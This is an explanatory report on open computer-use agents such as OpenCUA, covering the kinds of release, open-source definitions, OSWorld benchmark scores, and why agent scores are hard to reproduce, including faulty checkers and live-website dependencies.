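# Open-source computer-use agents: effects on reproducibility and safety testing

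## What is a computer-use agent, and which parts of it can be released?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks on a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. People use these agents to fill in forms, test software and work in programs designed for people to operate with a mouse. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to theirs over the internet. Other developers, including university laboratories and the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba, publish parts of their agents for anyone to download. Agents described as "open" differ widely in how much of their material is published, and outsiders can check only the material they can obtain.

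### The agent loop

A computer-use agent works in a loop. One example on the project page for OpenCUA, an agent from the XLANG laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, is the task of installing the autoDocstring extension in the code editor VS Code. A program takes a screenshot of the desktop and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model returns an action, such as a click at the position of the Extensions icon. The program performs the click, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The model might then return the word "autoDocstring" for the search box and, after the next screenshot, a click on the Install button. Once the extension is installed, the model returns a termination action and the program stops. The program also stops if the agent reaches its step budget, the maximum number of actions allowed per task.

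*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) represents such a run as a sequence (I, ⟨s₀, a₀⟩, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨s_T, a_T⟩), where I is the instruction, sᵢ is the state of the computer at step i, and aᵢ is the action taken at that step. The model predicts the next action from the instruction and the states and actions so far, giving the probability P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ). In OpenCUA, the model receives each state as a screenshot and chooses from a short list of actions: click, drag, scroll, type, press a key, wait, or end the run by reporting success or failure.

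The model in a computer-use agent requests actions, and the code around it carries them out. This code, called the harness, sends the model observations, turns its output into actions and decides when to stop. In OpenAI's guide for developers, the customer supplies the machine and runs the actions the model requests. A request is marked "completed" when the model has finished writing it, before the action is carried out. A later version of the guide includes a toy task in which the model must open a panel on a fictional parcel-pickup page and report the locker number. The harness permits only screenshots and a left click on the control that opens the panel. It also blocks the page's network requests, allows at most six calls to the model, and inspects the page before reporting success.

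Many agents in 2026 no longer click one button at a time. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short programs, which can combine several clicks with loops and conditions. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the model choose at each step whether it needs a screenshot, whether to click or run a command, and what to keep in its notes. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested this harness with eight frontier models on the second version of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark described below. Compared with a harness that limited the same models to batches of mouse and keyboard actions, it raised the mean partial score by 19.6 points and cut the number of steps by 53 percent, with no change to the models' weights. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a developer who publishes only one leaves a good part of the score unexplained.

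### The parts a developer can publish

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they come as a large file. The download for OpenGVLab's *ScaleCUA-32B*, an agent with about 32 billion weights, is 66.9 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, but running it properly takes a matching harness. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a platform that puts many agents and test environments behind one interface, needed a separate harness for each of 14 model families. Small details can stop a harness from working. According to the model card of *OpenCUA* (the page that accompanies the download), the 7-billion-parameter version gives click positions in pixels on a resized copy of the screenshot, while a related model gives them as fractions of the screen's width and height. A harness that confuses the two will send every click to the wrong place,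 making the model seem less capable than it is.

Training code produces the weights from training data. For OpenCUA, people recorded themselves working on their own computers. Software then condensed thousands of mouse movements and key presses into a few meaningful actions, each paired with an image of the screen just before it. A useful release of the training code includes the settings used for the training run.

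Testing needs two more parts, an environment and a checker. The environment is the virtual machine, browser or phone emulator in which the agent runs. The checker is a program that inspects the environment after the run to check whether the agent did the task. In the VS Code example, it could read the editor's list of installed extensions instead of relying on the agent's own report.

The last part is the trajectory, the recorded sequence of screenshots, reasoning and actions from one run. Trajectories let outsiders study what a closed model did without access to the model. If enough of them circulate, other developers can also use them to train models that gain some of the closed model's ability, even if its weights stay secret. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, on successful desktop trajectories from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its success rate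 on separate desktop tasks rose from at most 27.1 percent before training to 44.8 percent after.

### Four kinds of release

Most releases resemble one of four combinations of these parts. Besides the agents already named, the table includes Agent S, a harness from the company Simular, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model from ByteDance.

| Kind of release | Example | What outsiders get | What they still lack |
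|---|---|---|---|
| Sample code around a closed model | OpenAI's and Anthropic's demo applications | A simple harness and a place to try it | Weights, training data, training code |
| Open harness that calls closed models | Agent S | The working agent program, to read and change | The closed models that it calls |
| Open weights | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | The trained model, to run and alter on their own machines | Training data and the code that produced the weights |
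| Full release | OpenCUA, with gaps | Weights, recording tool, evaluation code, much of the data | Some of the data, the original training code |

A demo application can have an open licence even when the model it uses has not been released. Ecosyste.ms' *openai-cua-sample-app* lists OpenAI's demo repository as created in March 2025 and licensed under MIT, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The licence covers the code around the model, which stays on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 CUA Sample App* instructs users to enter a paid access key to run the demo. Anthropic took the same approach when it introduced computer use in October 2024. On the morning of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison started its demo with one command, which set up a ready-made Linux desktop on his laptop and passed his Anthropic key to it.

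With an open harness, researchers can change how the agent observes and acts while keeping the model the same. In such frameworks, a GPT-family model usually makes the plan and a second, more specialised model finds the spot on the screen to click, according to XLANG's *OSWorld* page. The first release of OpenGCUA is also in this group, with the harness, the prompts and the trajectories of all eight models, but no trained model. Zhou, Li and colleagues made it because the developers of frontier systems such as GPT-6 Astra withhold the weights, full prompts, the harness for real devices, the software that controls those devices, and trajectories.

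Open weights give users control over their copy of a model. A researcher can keep a copy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B for years, inspect its internals and train it further, and ByteDance cannot withdraw or update that copy. The distinction between an open-we weights release and a full release is unclear. OpenGVLab, for instance, released ScaleCUA-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and names the dataset used to train it.

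OpenCUA comes closest to a full release of weights, training data, training code and evaluation code, but an outsider cannot repeat the whole process from the published files. XLANG published the recording tool, a dataset, a benchmark, the models and code. According to a footnote in the paper by Wang and colleagues, the training set for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models had 41,428 trajectories, but the public dataset has 22,625. The company Moonshot AI had annotated the Linux portion and agreed to release about 5,000 of those trajectories. Moonshot's Kimi team also owned the training infrastructure, and the *OpenCUA* model card listed training code as still to come. XLANG started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, to write the step-by-step reasoning added to the human demonstrations.

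Licences also need to be checked for each part and version. An early model card for the largest *OpenCUA* model named the MIT licence but limited the model to "research and educational purposes only", a restriction that the MIT licence does not contain. The newer card, XLANG's *OpenCUA-72B*, permits research and commercial use. The company Cua, which makes virtual desktops and test tools for agents, keeps most of its code under the MIT licence. Its desktop application's terms, however, forbid a competing hosted service for two years after each version ships, and in October 2026 Cua moved one of its benchmarks from the MIT licence to those terms.

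### Open weights and open source

Developers often call any agent with downloadable weights "open source". OpenCUA, for example, lists UI-TARS and Qwen models under that heading in its results tables. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is stricter. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The same conditions apply to weights released on their own, so weights under a permissive licence with no training code or account of the data are open weights, not open source.

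The Open Source Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that the definition's data requirements depend on what the law allows. Developers must share data that anyone may redistribute. For data that is public or for sale but cannot be redistributed, they must say where to get it. For data that cannot be shared, such as personal information, a detailed description is enough. Critics hold that anything short of full access undermines reproducibility, transparency and security. The organisation replies that requiring full access would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine.

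Both sides have a point about computer-use agents. Recordings of people at their own computers are full of private details, so the exception suits them well, but a description of the recordings isn't enough to train the same agent again. More simply, OpenCUA probably doesn't meet the definition because its training code is missing. The list of prohibited uses on one of its model cards is also hard to reconcile with the freedom to use a system for any purpose. Because of that freedom, the definition doesn't enforce responsible development, though it doesn't prevent it either. The Open Source Initiative treats responsible development as a separate discussion.

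### OSWorld

Most claims about these agents rest on a benchmark called OSWorld, which XLANG and partners at Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Waterloo introduced in 2024. It has 369 tasks in real applications, including web browsing, file handling and tasks across several programs. Each task starts from a prepared state of a virtual machine. When the agent finishes, a script inspects the machine and scores the result, using a library of 134 checker functions. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to load, so XLANG lets testers skip them and run 361. In the original study, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks and the best model completed 12 percent. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 78.7 percent in tests by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. XLANG issued a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025 and the harder OSWorld 2.0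 in June 2026. The maintainers will also run other people's agents and post the scores with the trajectories. Entrants must disclose their agent's code but may keep its model closed.

### Three ways to reproduce a result

When someone reports that an agent solved 45 percent of OSWorld, "reproducing" the figure can mean three different undertakings.

The least demanding form of reproduction is to rerun the published evaluation with the same model, harness, environment, checkers and step budget. With a closed model, this works only while the developer keeps serving that model. Open weights remove the dependence on the developer, but other dependencies remain. For example, a new release of the widely used Transformers software library renamed a setting, which broke the loading of XLANG's *OpenCUA-7B*, and an outside contributor had to propose a fix. A rerun also requires a runnable evaluation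 script, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found was missing for most earlier scores. They therefore published their own figures as reference scores rather than reproductions, together with the configuration that produces them.

A second team can also rebuild the result from its description, writing its own version of whatever the first team did not supply. This is a stricter test, because a finding that passes it does not depend on a quirk of the original code. OSWorld's virtual machine comes as a finished disk image without build instructions, so the CUA-Lite team worked out what was inside and rebuilt the desktop as a lighter container, keeping the tasks and checkers. The team then ran 13 models on both versions, using the 332 tasks that suited the comparison. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average and 5.0 at most, and the two rankings of the models were almost identical. Rebuilding can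 also expose a weak claim. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe an attempt to replicate seven papers on language models whose reasoning had supposedly improved after a type of further training. The gains disappeared because the papers had reported far too low a score for the models before that training. Differences in the wording of a prompt, or in how a program reads the model's answer, can be enough to cause such errors.

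Retraining starts from the data and the training code and produces new weights. Only retraining can test a claim about why an agent works. Wang and colleagues report that training on demonstrations alone produced a model with a 4.4 percent success rate on OSWorld, and they credit much of the later improvement to the written reasoning they added. Someone who has only the finished weights can confirm the final score but not that explanation. Retraining can be affordable for small models, since each training run in the CUA-Lite study used a single machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Even with every file, an exact copy is unlikely, because a model's creators struggle to repeat their own training reliably, as the Open Source Initiative points out. A realistic goal is a retrained agent that behaves much like the original and benefits from the same data and methods.

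## How capable are the openly released agents?

The best openly released agents now do well on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. Its maintainers measured a success rate of 34.8 percent for OpenCUA-32B in July 2025 and 73.1 percent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' workbook. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any single model in August 2026, at 86.0 percent. The gap between open and closed models is much wider on long tasks and in less familiar software, at least for the small open models that an ordinary laboratory can run.

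### How XLANG built OpenCUA

OpenCUA, which XLANG released in August 2025, is documented more fully than most agents. Wang and colleagues gave a safety reason for the release. They expect agents to make consequential decisions on people's behalf, and argue that researchers need open systems to study their abilities, limits and risks. They also complain that developers often give too little detail about training for others to reproduce it, even with the data.

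XLANG's recording program, AgentNet Tool, runs in the background while someone does a task on a Windows, macOS or Ubuntu computer. It captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is a text description of windows and buttons that screen readers use. The person then edits the recording and writes an instruction stating the goal. One such instruction on XLANG's project page is to calculate the average and standard deviation of some scores in Google Sheets.

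Annotators worked from a list of about 200 applications and websites. XLANG asked for tasks of more than 15 steps, rejected any with fewer than five, and graded every task by hand. The public dataset, AgentNet, averages 18.6 steps per task. XLANG excluded OSWorld's tasks from the dataset so that OpenCUA could not do well on that benchmark by memorising answers. Annotators could leave mistakes in their recordings, because an agent trained only on perfect runs gets no examples of how to recover from an error.

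Software then condensed each recording into state-action pairs, merging scrolls and joining key presses into strings of text. For each click, it selected the last visibly different frame from before the pointer started moving. In a frame from the instant before the click, the pointer would already be on the button, and a model could learn to click wherever the pointer happens to be.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet added reasoning to each step in three parts: a description of the screen, a thought that reviews earlier steps and plans the next one, and a short statement of the action. Claude also compared screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether it was correct. Incorrect steps were left out of training, but Claude used its notes on them when writing the reasoning for later steps, which gave the model examples of noticing and fixing mistakes. Claude could see the person's action as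 it wrote, with a red marker where they had clicked, so its reasoning is a plausible explanation of a known action and may not match what the person was thinking.

### OpenCUA's scores

XLANG tested the agents on OSWorld-Verified with three step budgets. The table gives success rates in percent, with two closed models for comparison.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-7B | 24.3 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
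| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7 | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 26.0 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.2 | 43.9 | 41.5 |

Larger models did better, but allowing more than 50 steps barely improved results. Skills carried over between operating systems. In an experiment with an older base model, training only on Windows and macOS recordings raised the score on OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu.

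At 100 steps, OpenCUA-72B scored 3.5 points higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, but the Claude model dated from May 2025 and OpenCUA-72B came out in October. By the end of October, the maintainers had measured 62.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost 18 points above OpenCUA-72B.

Running OSWorld takes many virtual machines, so XLANG also made an offline test called AgentNetBench. It has 100 tasks from the AgentNet dataset, all on Windows or macOS. The model receives a recorded screenshot and the steps so far, then proposes the next action. A program compares this action with several that annotators marked as acceptable at that point. The test is fast and gives stable results, but it doesn't measure whether the model can recover from its own mistakes.

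An agent that got 75 percent of its actions right and could not recover from an error would finish a ten-step task only about 6 percent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model that can read images, averaged 67.0 percent on the offline test, AgentNetBench, but completed only 5.0 percent of tasks on the live one, OSWorld-Verified. OpenCUA-7B scored higher than OpenAI's model offline, 75.2 percent to 73.1, but lower on the live test. OpenCUA may have had an advantage offline, since the test tasks come from the same collection as its training data. AgentNetBench is useful for checking a model during development, but it is a poor guide to whether the finished agent can complete a job.

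### Releases after OpenCUA

Smaller models soon matched OpenCUA-72B. In January 2026, EvoCUA-8B, from the Chinese company Meituan, scored 46.1 percent with 50 steps. This was slightly higher than the score of OpenCUA-72B, which has about nine times as many parameters, with the same number of steps. A larger EvoCUA model scored 56.7 percent. Alibaba's Tongyi Lab then released GUI-Owl-1.5 in six sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters (*Alibaba Tongyi Lab Open Sources GUI-Owl-1.5 and Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, 2026).

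Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored well above that level in April, about as well as the closed models of that spring. The maintainers had measured 72.1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a reported score of 75.0 percent. XLANG classes Kimi K2.6 as a general model, meaning that it can also hold a conversation or write code, whereas OpenCUA and GUI-Owl are specialised models trained to operate computers.

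The leaderboard does not show which models have downloadable weights, so the table below relies on other evidence. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran EvoCUA-8B and the 8-billion-parameter GUI-Owl-1.5 on their own graphics processors. They also count Kimi K2.6 as open and cite its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, although they ran it through Moonshot's paid service. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues ran EvoCUA-8B, UI-Venus-2-9B and Qwen3.8-27B as open-weight models on CUA-Lite, their shared test platform.

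| Model | Evidence that the weights are public | OSWorld-Verified score | Step budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-72B | XLANG's release | 45.0% | 100 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Run by two outside teams | 46.1% | 50 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | Report of the release; outsiders ran the 8B version | 55.4% | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Hugging Face page that Wei and colleagues cite | 73.1% | 100 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Run by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | No verified score | – |
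| Qwen3.8-27B | Developer's download page | No verified score; developer reports 84.3% | Not stated |

Microsoft's Fara-7B, a small agent from November 2025, has no entry among the verified single-model results. Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French developer H Company, has one of the best results, with an average of 80.4 percent over two runs in April 2026. The leaderboard alone doesn't show whether its weights count as open. If they do, an open agent is only 5.6 points behind Claude Fable 5.

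Developers can also get a capable agent by using an open harness with a closed model. Simular's Agent S3, one such harness, scored 62.6 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5 in October 2025, when OpenCUA-72B's score was 45.0 percent. Running each task ten times and selecting one attempt raised Agent S3's score to 69.9 percent.

### Partial releases

Some developers release the weights for only part of a model family. On August 3, 2026, Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that accepts text and images, and scheduled its weights for release the following week. The version with published weights accepts only text. The version that Alibaba hosts also accepts images and has built-in tools and a longer default context.

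This difference matters more for computer use than for most other work, because the downloadable model cannot read a screenshot. A researcher could give it the accessibility tree instead, or pair it with a smaller model that finds things on the screen. Either way, the agent would differ from the one Alibaba sells, so a safety test of one might not apply to the other. People who want a downloadable Qwen3.8 agent that can see the screen have to use Qwen3.8-27B, which has about a ninetieth of the parameters.

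ByteDance may also have kept the weights of its newer model private. Its downloadable UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 27.4 percent on OSWorld-Verified, while the later UI-TARS-2 scored 53.1 percent in October 2025. A year after that, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues still used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to represent the family in their tests. Their choice is only weak evidence that the newer weights were unavailable, since the researchers had other reasons to prefer small models.

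### The gap on OSWorld-Verified

Kimi K2.6 has the highest verified score of any agent with public weights, 12.9 points below Claude Fable 5. Part of that gap comes from timing, because the maintainers tested Kimi K2.6 in April and Claude Fable 5 in August, and open developers released stronger models in between.

Qwen reports that its 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 84.3 percent, which would put it within two points of Claude Fable 5. The previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 63.9 percent on the same list. Qwen does not give the harness or step budget for the new score on the download page. However, its figure for another of its models, Qwen3.7-Plus, matches the maintainers' result exactly, which is some evidence that the new score is reliable.

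Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured a much lower score for Qwen3.8-27B, 59.2 percent on 332 OSWorld tasks with the model's reasoning switched off. Qwen leaves reasoning on by default, but switching it on lowered the score to 44.5 percent. A generally harsher test could explain only a little of the gap, because Claude Opus 5 came within 4.7 points of its verified result in the same study and UI-TARS-1.5-7B within 0.1 points. Probably either Qwen3.8-27B worked poorly with the study's harness or Qwen's unpublished set-up helps it a great deal. Until the maintainers test the model, 84.3 percent is best read as what it can do under its developer's conditions.

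In the same study, with default settings, the best open model trailed the best closed one by about 11 points on AndroidLab, which tests phone apps, and 18 points on WebVoyager, which tests browsing on copies of real websites. The gap was 31 points on WindowsAgentArena, which uses the Windows desktop, and 41 points on MobileGym, a simulated phone, although turning on Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning cut the MobileGym gap to 22. The open models' gap of about 20 points on OSWorld falls within this range.

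### Unfamiliar software

A high OSWorld score is less informative if an agent has mainly learned to handle OSWorld's applications. Wei and colleagues tested how well scores carry over to OpenComputer, their collection of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. AI agents wrote the programs that check the results. Each task has about seven checks, and a tested agent succeeds only if it passes all of them.

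| Model | Access | Reported OSWorld-Verified score | OpenComputer score | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 75.0% | 68.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 72.5% | 64.4% | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 73.1% | 58.8% | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 56.2% | 32.3% | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open | 41.8% | 7.8% | 34.0 |
| EvoCUA-8B | Open | 46.1% | 10.9% | 35.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open | 52.3% | 5.7% | 46.6 |

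Wei and colleagues conclude that the open models generalise poorly from one benchmark to another. The change in the models' ranking is better evidence for this than their drops in score. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a specialised agent, is 10.5 points ahead of the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld-Verified but slightly behind it on OpenComputer. The drops alone don't prove poor generalisation, because if the new tasks are harder, weak models will lose more points than strong ones even when nobody has trained for the old test.

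One possible cause is training on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Developers have good reasons to train on OSWorld's desktop, which is free and comes with checkers. The CUA-Lite platform includes 20,289 training tasks for it, plus 707 tasks made by rewording the benchmark's own requests. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues advise against training on the reworded tasks because a model would overfit to OSWorld. The OpenComputer results are consistent with some overfitting in the specialised agents, but other weaknesses could also explain them.

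Strict scoring does not explain the gap either, since GPT-5.4 passed 88.4 percent of the checks on an average task, compared with 38.1 percent for EvoCUA-8B and 27.8 percent for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. The smaller agents also took more steps, averaging 67 and 74 against GPT-5.4's 19, although GPT-5.4 often combined several operations in one step. Faulty checkers are unlikely to explain the gap, since they agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 sampled tasks.

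On OpenComputer, Google's closed model Gemini 3 Flash completed 16.4 percent of the tasks, about half as many as the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Gemini had no built-in set of desktop actions in this test, so Wei and colleagues prompted it to write its actions in Qwen's format. Size seems to matter a good deal among the open models. Kimi K2.6, which is much larger than the others, came within six points of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

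### Long tasks

Most OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes. XLANG's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, tracing the order through email and bank records, and looking up missing employee details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. Another piece of information is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user about it instead of guessing.

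The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, which allow two kinds of score. According to the research group Epoch AI, binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8 percent but completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks. The same model scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 completed about 13 percent of these tasks, using less than a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Claude Opus 4.8.

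XLANG found that these models forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero even when partial scores stayed high.

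Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested open models on OSWorld 2.1, a later version with the same number of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B scored 2.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.1 percent. They do not name the metric, but the scores appear to include partial credit. They used 99 of the tasks, apparently with one attempt at each, so a binary score, which counts only completed tasks, could be 62.6 or 63.6 percent but not 63.1. GPT-5.5's 38.6 percent is also about three times its binary accuracy on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Opus 5 therefore did not complete 63 percent of the tasks, and Qwen3.8-27B earned almost no credit even for partial work.

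Reasoning accounts for much of the difference. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues by default ran the Qwen models with reasoning off and the closed models at medium reasoning effort, then repeated many of the tests with other settings.

| Model | Reasoning | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 59.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | On | 44.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 48.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 71.1% | 38.6% |
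| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 60.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 73.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Medium | 78.7% | 63.1% |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 did worse than Qwen3.8-27B on OSWorld and only 3.4 points better on OSWorld 2.1. With reasoning, it was far ahead on both. Reasoning made GPT-5.5's runs longer, as it checked its work before stopping, but made Qwen3.8-27B's desktop runs 53 percent shorter. Perhaps Qwen3.8-27B has not learned to use reasoning to keep a long task on track. The harness could also be the cause, since some models need to see their earlier reasoning at every step. Moonshot warns that its newer Kimi K3 can become highly unstable if a harness doesn't return its earlier reasoning.

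The open models in this comparison were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and much larger ones exist. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that accepts images, about a hundred times the size of Qwen3.8-27B. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirmed that its weights are public. Moonshot's announcement includes no OSWorld scores. On JobBench, a test of professional tasks, Moonshot reports 52.9 for Kimi K3 and 57.4 for Claude Fable 5, while Qwen reports 33.4 for Qwen3.8-27B. Although JobBench is a different kind of test, these results suggest that Kimi K3 would do far better on long computer tasks than the small models did. The 61-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1 is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap between open and closed models in general.

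Few outsiders can run a model of that size themselves. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for Kimi K3, while Wei and colleagues used two H100 graphics processors for their small open models. A laboratory without the hardware for Kimi K3 can test it through a hosted service, much as it would a closed model.

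## Why are agents' benchmark scores hard to reproduce?

OSWorld was open from its release in April 2024, when XLANG published its tasks, virtual machine and checkers after more than 400 hours of work on four rounds of checks. Anyone could run the benchmark, but laboratories that ran it at different times or on different machines could not safely compare their scores, because websites changed, programs loaded too slowly, and checkers rejected correct work. Published papers often left out details that another team would need. Agents also perform differently from one run to the next, even under the same conditions.

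### The OSWorld repair

Fifteen months after OSWorld's release, XLANG Lab had received about 300 reports of faults in the benchmark from Moonshot AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance, Simular and others. About ten people spent two months checking and fixing them. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025), which announced the repaired benchmark, describes the faults.

Some tasks depended on live websites. Google search and several shopping sites flagged the agents as bots and blocked them or showed CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors. NBA.com restricted access by location. Speedtest.net removed an export feature that one task relied on. Other sites changed their layout or addresses, so checkers could no longer find the content they were written to check. The same task could therefore be harder for an agent tested in 2025 than for one tested in 2024.

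Timing caused other faults. In one task, the user asks the agent to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. A setup program first presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to put the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice Writer is still loading, the cursor can end up somewhere else, and an agent that follows the instruction exactly can fail. Slower machines make this more likely. XLANG Lab describes "seemingly absurd situations" in which scores rose and fell with the machine's performance.

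Many instructions had more than one reasonable meaning. A user might ask for a purple background without giving the shade, or for Bluetooth to be switched off on a machine where it was already unavailable. Checkers often accepted only the answer their author intended. In one task, the agent had to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker rejected one of the two reasonable ways of treating the empty line between them. Other checkers marked spreadsheet formulas wrong because they differed from the expected ones, even though they gave the same results.

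People who found such faults had little reason to report them. According to XLANG Lab, groups gradually began using their own versions of the environment, and some altered tasks to get higher scores. In its announcement, the lab doesn't name these groups or say how many there were. Even honest repairs make scores harder to compare, because a laboratory that fixes a broken task only on its own machines is no longer running the same test as everyone else. Open code made such repairs easy, and no one was required to share them.

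XLANG rewrote checkers to accept several valid answers, made the setup program wait for applications to load, and replaced some heavily protected websites with similar ones. It also moved the benchmark's files off Google Drive, which had blocked downloads for everyone when demand was high. Testers could then run up to 50 virtual machines at once on Amazon's cloud, which cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes.

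The repaired benchmark replaced the old one in the same code repository, so XLANG asks people who run the latest version to compare their results only with the new scores. Tests with the same name can also differ. Cua's *OSWorld-Verified* page uses that name for a "curated subset" of tasks that run on a different test framework. Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of AI tests, has its own version of OSWorld that supports only some of the tasks. Scores also depend on the settings used. In XLANG's tests of the repaired benchmark, OpenAI's o3 model scored from 9.1 to 23.0 percent, depending on how many steps it was allowed.

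### A correct answer that scored zero

Some faults survived the repair or escaped notice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a wrong score comes about. The user in the task lives in Shenzhen's Futian district and needs a visa for Macau. They ask the agent to find the addresses of five 24-hour self-service machines in the district and save them, in Chinese, in an open Word document.

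The agents typically wrote a title followed by the five addresses the user had asked for. The checker split this text at every space and line break and required exactly three pieces. A title and five addresses make at least six, so the checker gave a score of zero whether or not the addresses were correct. Five correct addresses without a title would also have failed, so an agent that followed the user's request could not pass.

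Agents failed all three attempts at the original task. Researchers then had GPT-5 rewrite the instruction to match the checker, so that it asked for three addresses, each on its own line, with no other text. Agents passed all three attempts at the new version, although their ability to search the web and edit a document had not changed.

In another task, the user asks the agent to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the Ubuntu setting that controls dimming and turned it off. The checker looked at a different setting, the length of time before the computer counts as inactive, and marked the task as failed.

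*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its screenshots, reasoning and actions. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. According to the final labels, the benchmark was at fault in 15.3 percent of the 150 runs, because either the agent had completed the task or the task was impossible.

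For OSWorld-Verified, 10 of the 57 failures sampled were due to errors in the benchmark. In eight, the checker had rejected a valid solution, and in the other two, the task was broken. One task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from 10 to 29 percent. The sample also contained only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often checkers accept incorrect work.

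Dong and colleagues could do this audit because other researchers had published full trajectories of the runs, including screenshots. Without the screenshots, one AI judge found 8 wrongly rejected solutions instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Auditors would have missed many of the errors if the researchers had published scores without screenshots.

### Tasks that kept changing

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the repair. One author inspected and sorted all 361 tasks, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most of the review's percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

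Reviewers found serious errors in about 10 percent of tasks, a rate they consider normal for AI benchmarks. In one task, the user asks for hire cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pick-up and return times of noon, which the user never mentions. Another checker is too lenient. The user asks the agent to zoom out a little from 260 percent in a spreadsheet, and the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10 percent. A third task has the wrong reference answer, 24.93, where the reviewers calculated 25.27.

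About 10 percent of tasks rely on live data from the internet, so the benchmark can change even if no one edits it. One task's checker looks for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so the task would become impossible to pass if TripAdvisor redesigned the page.

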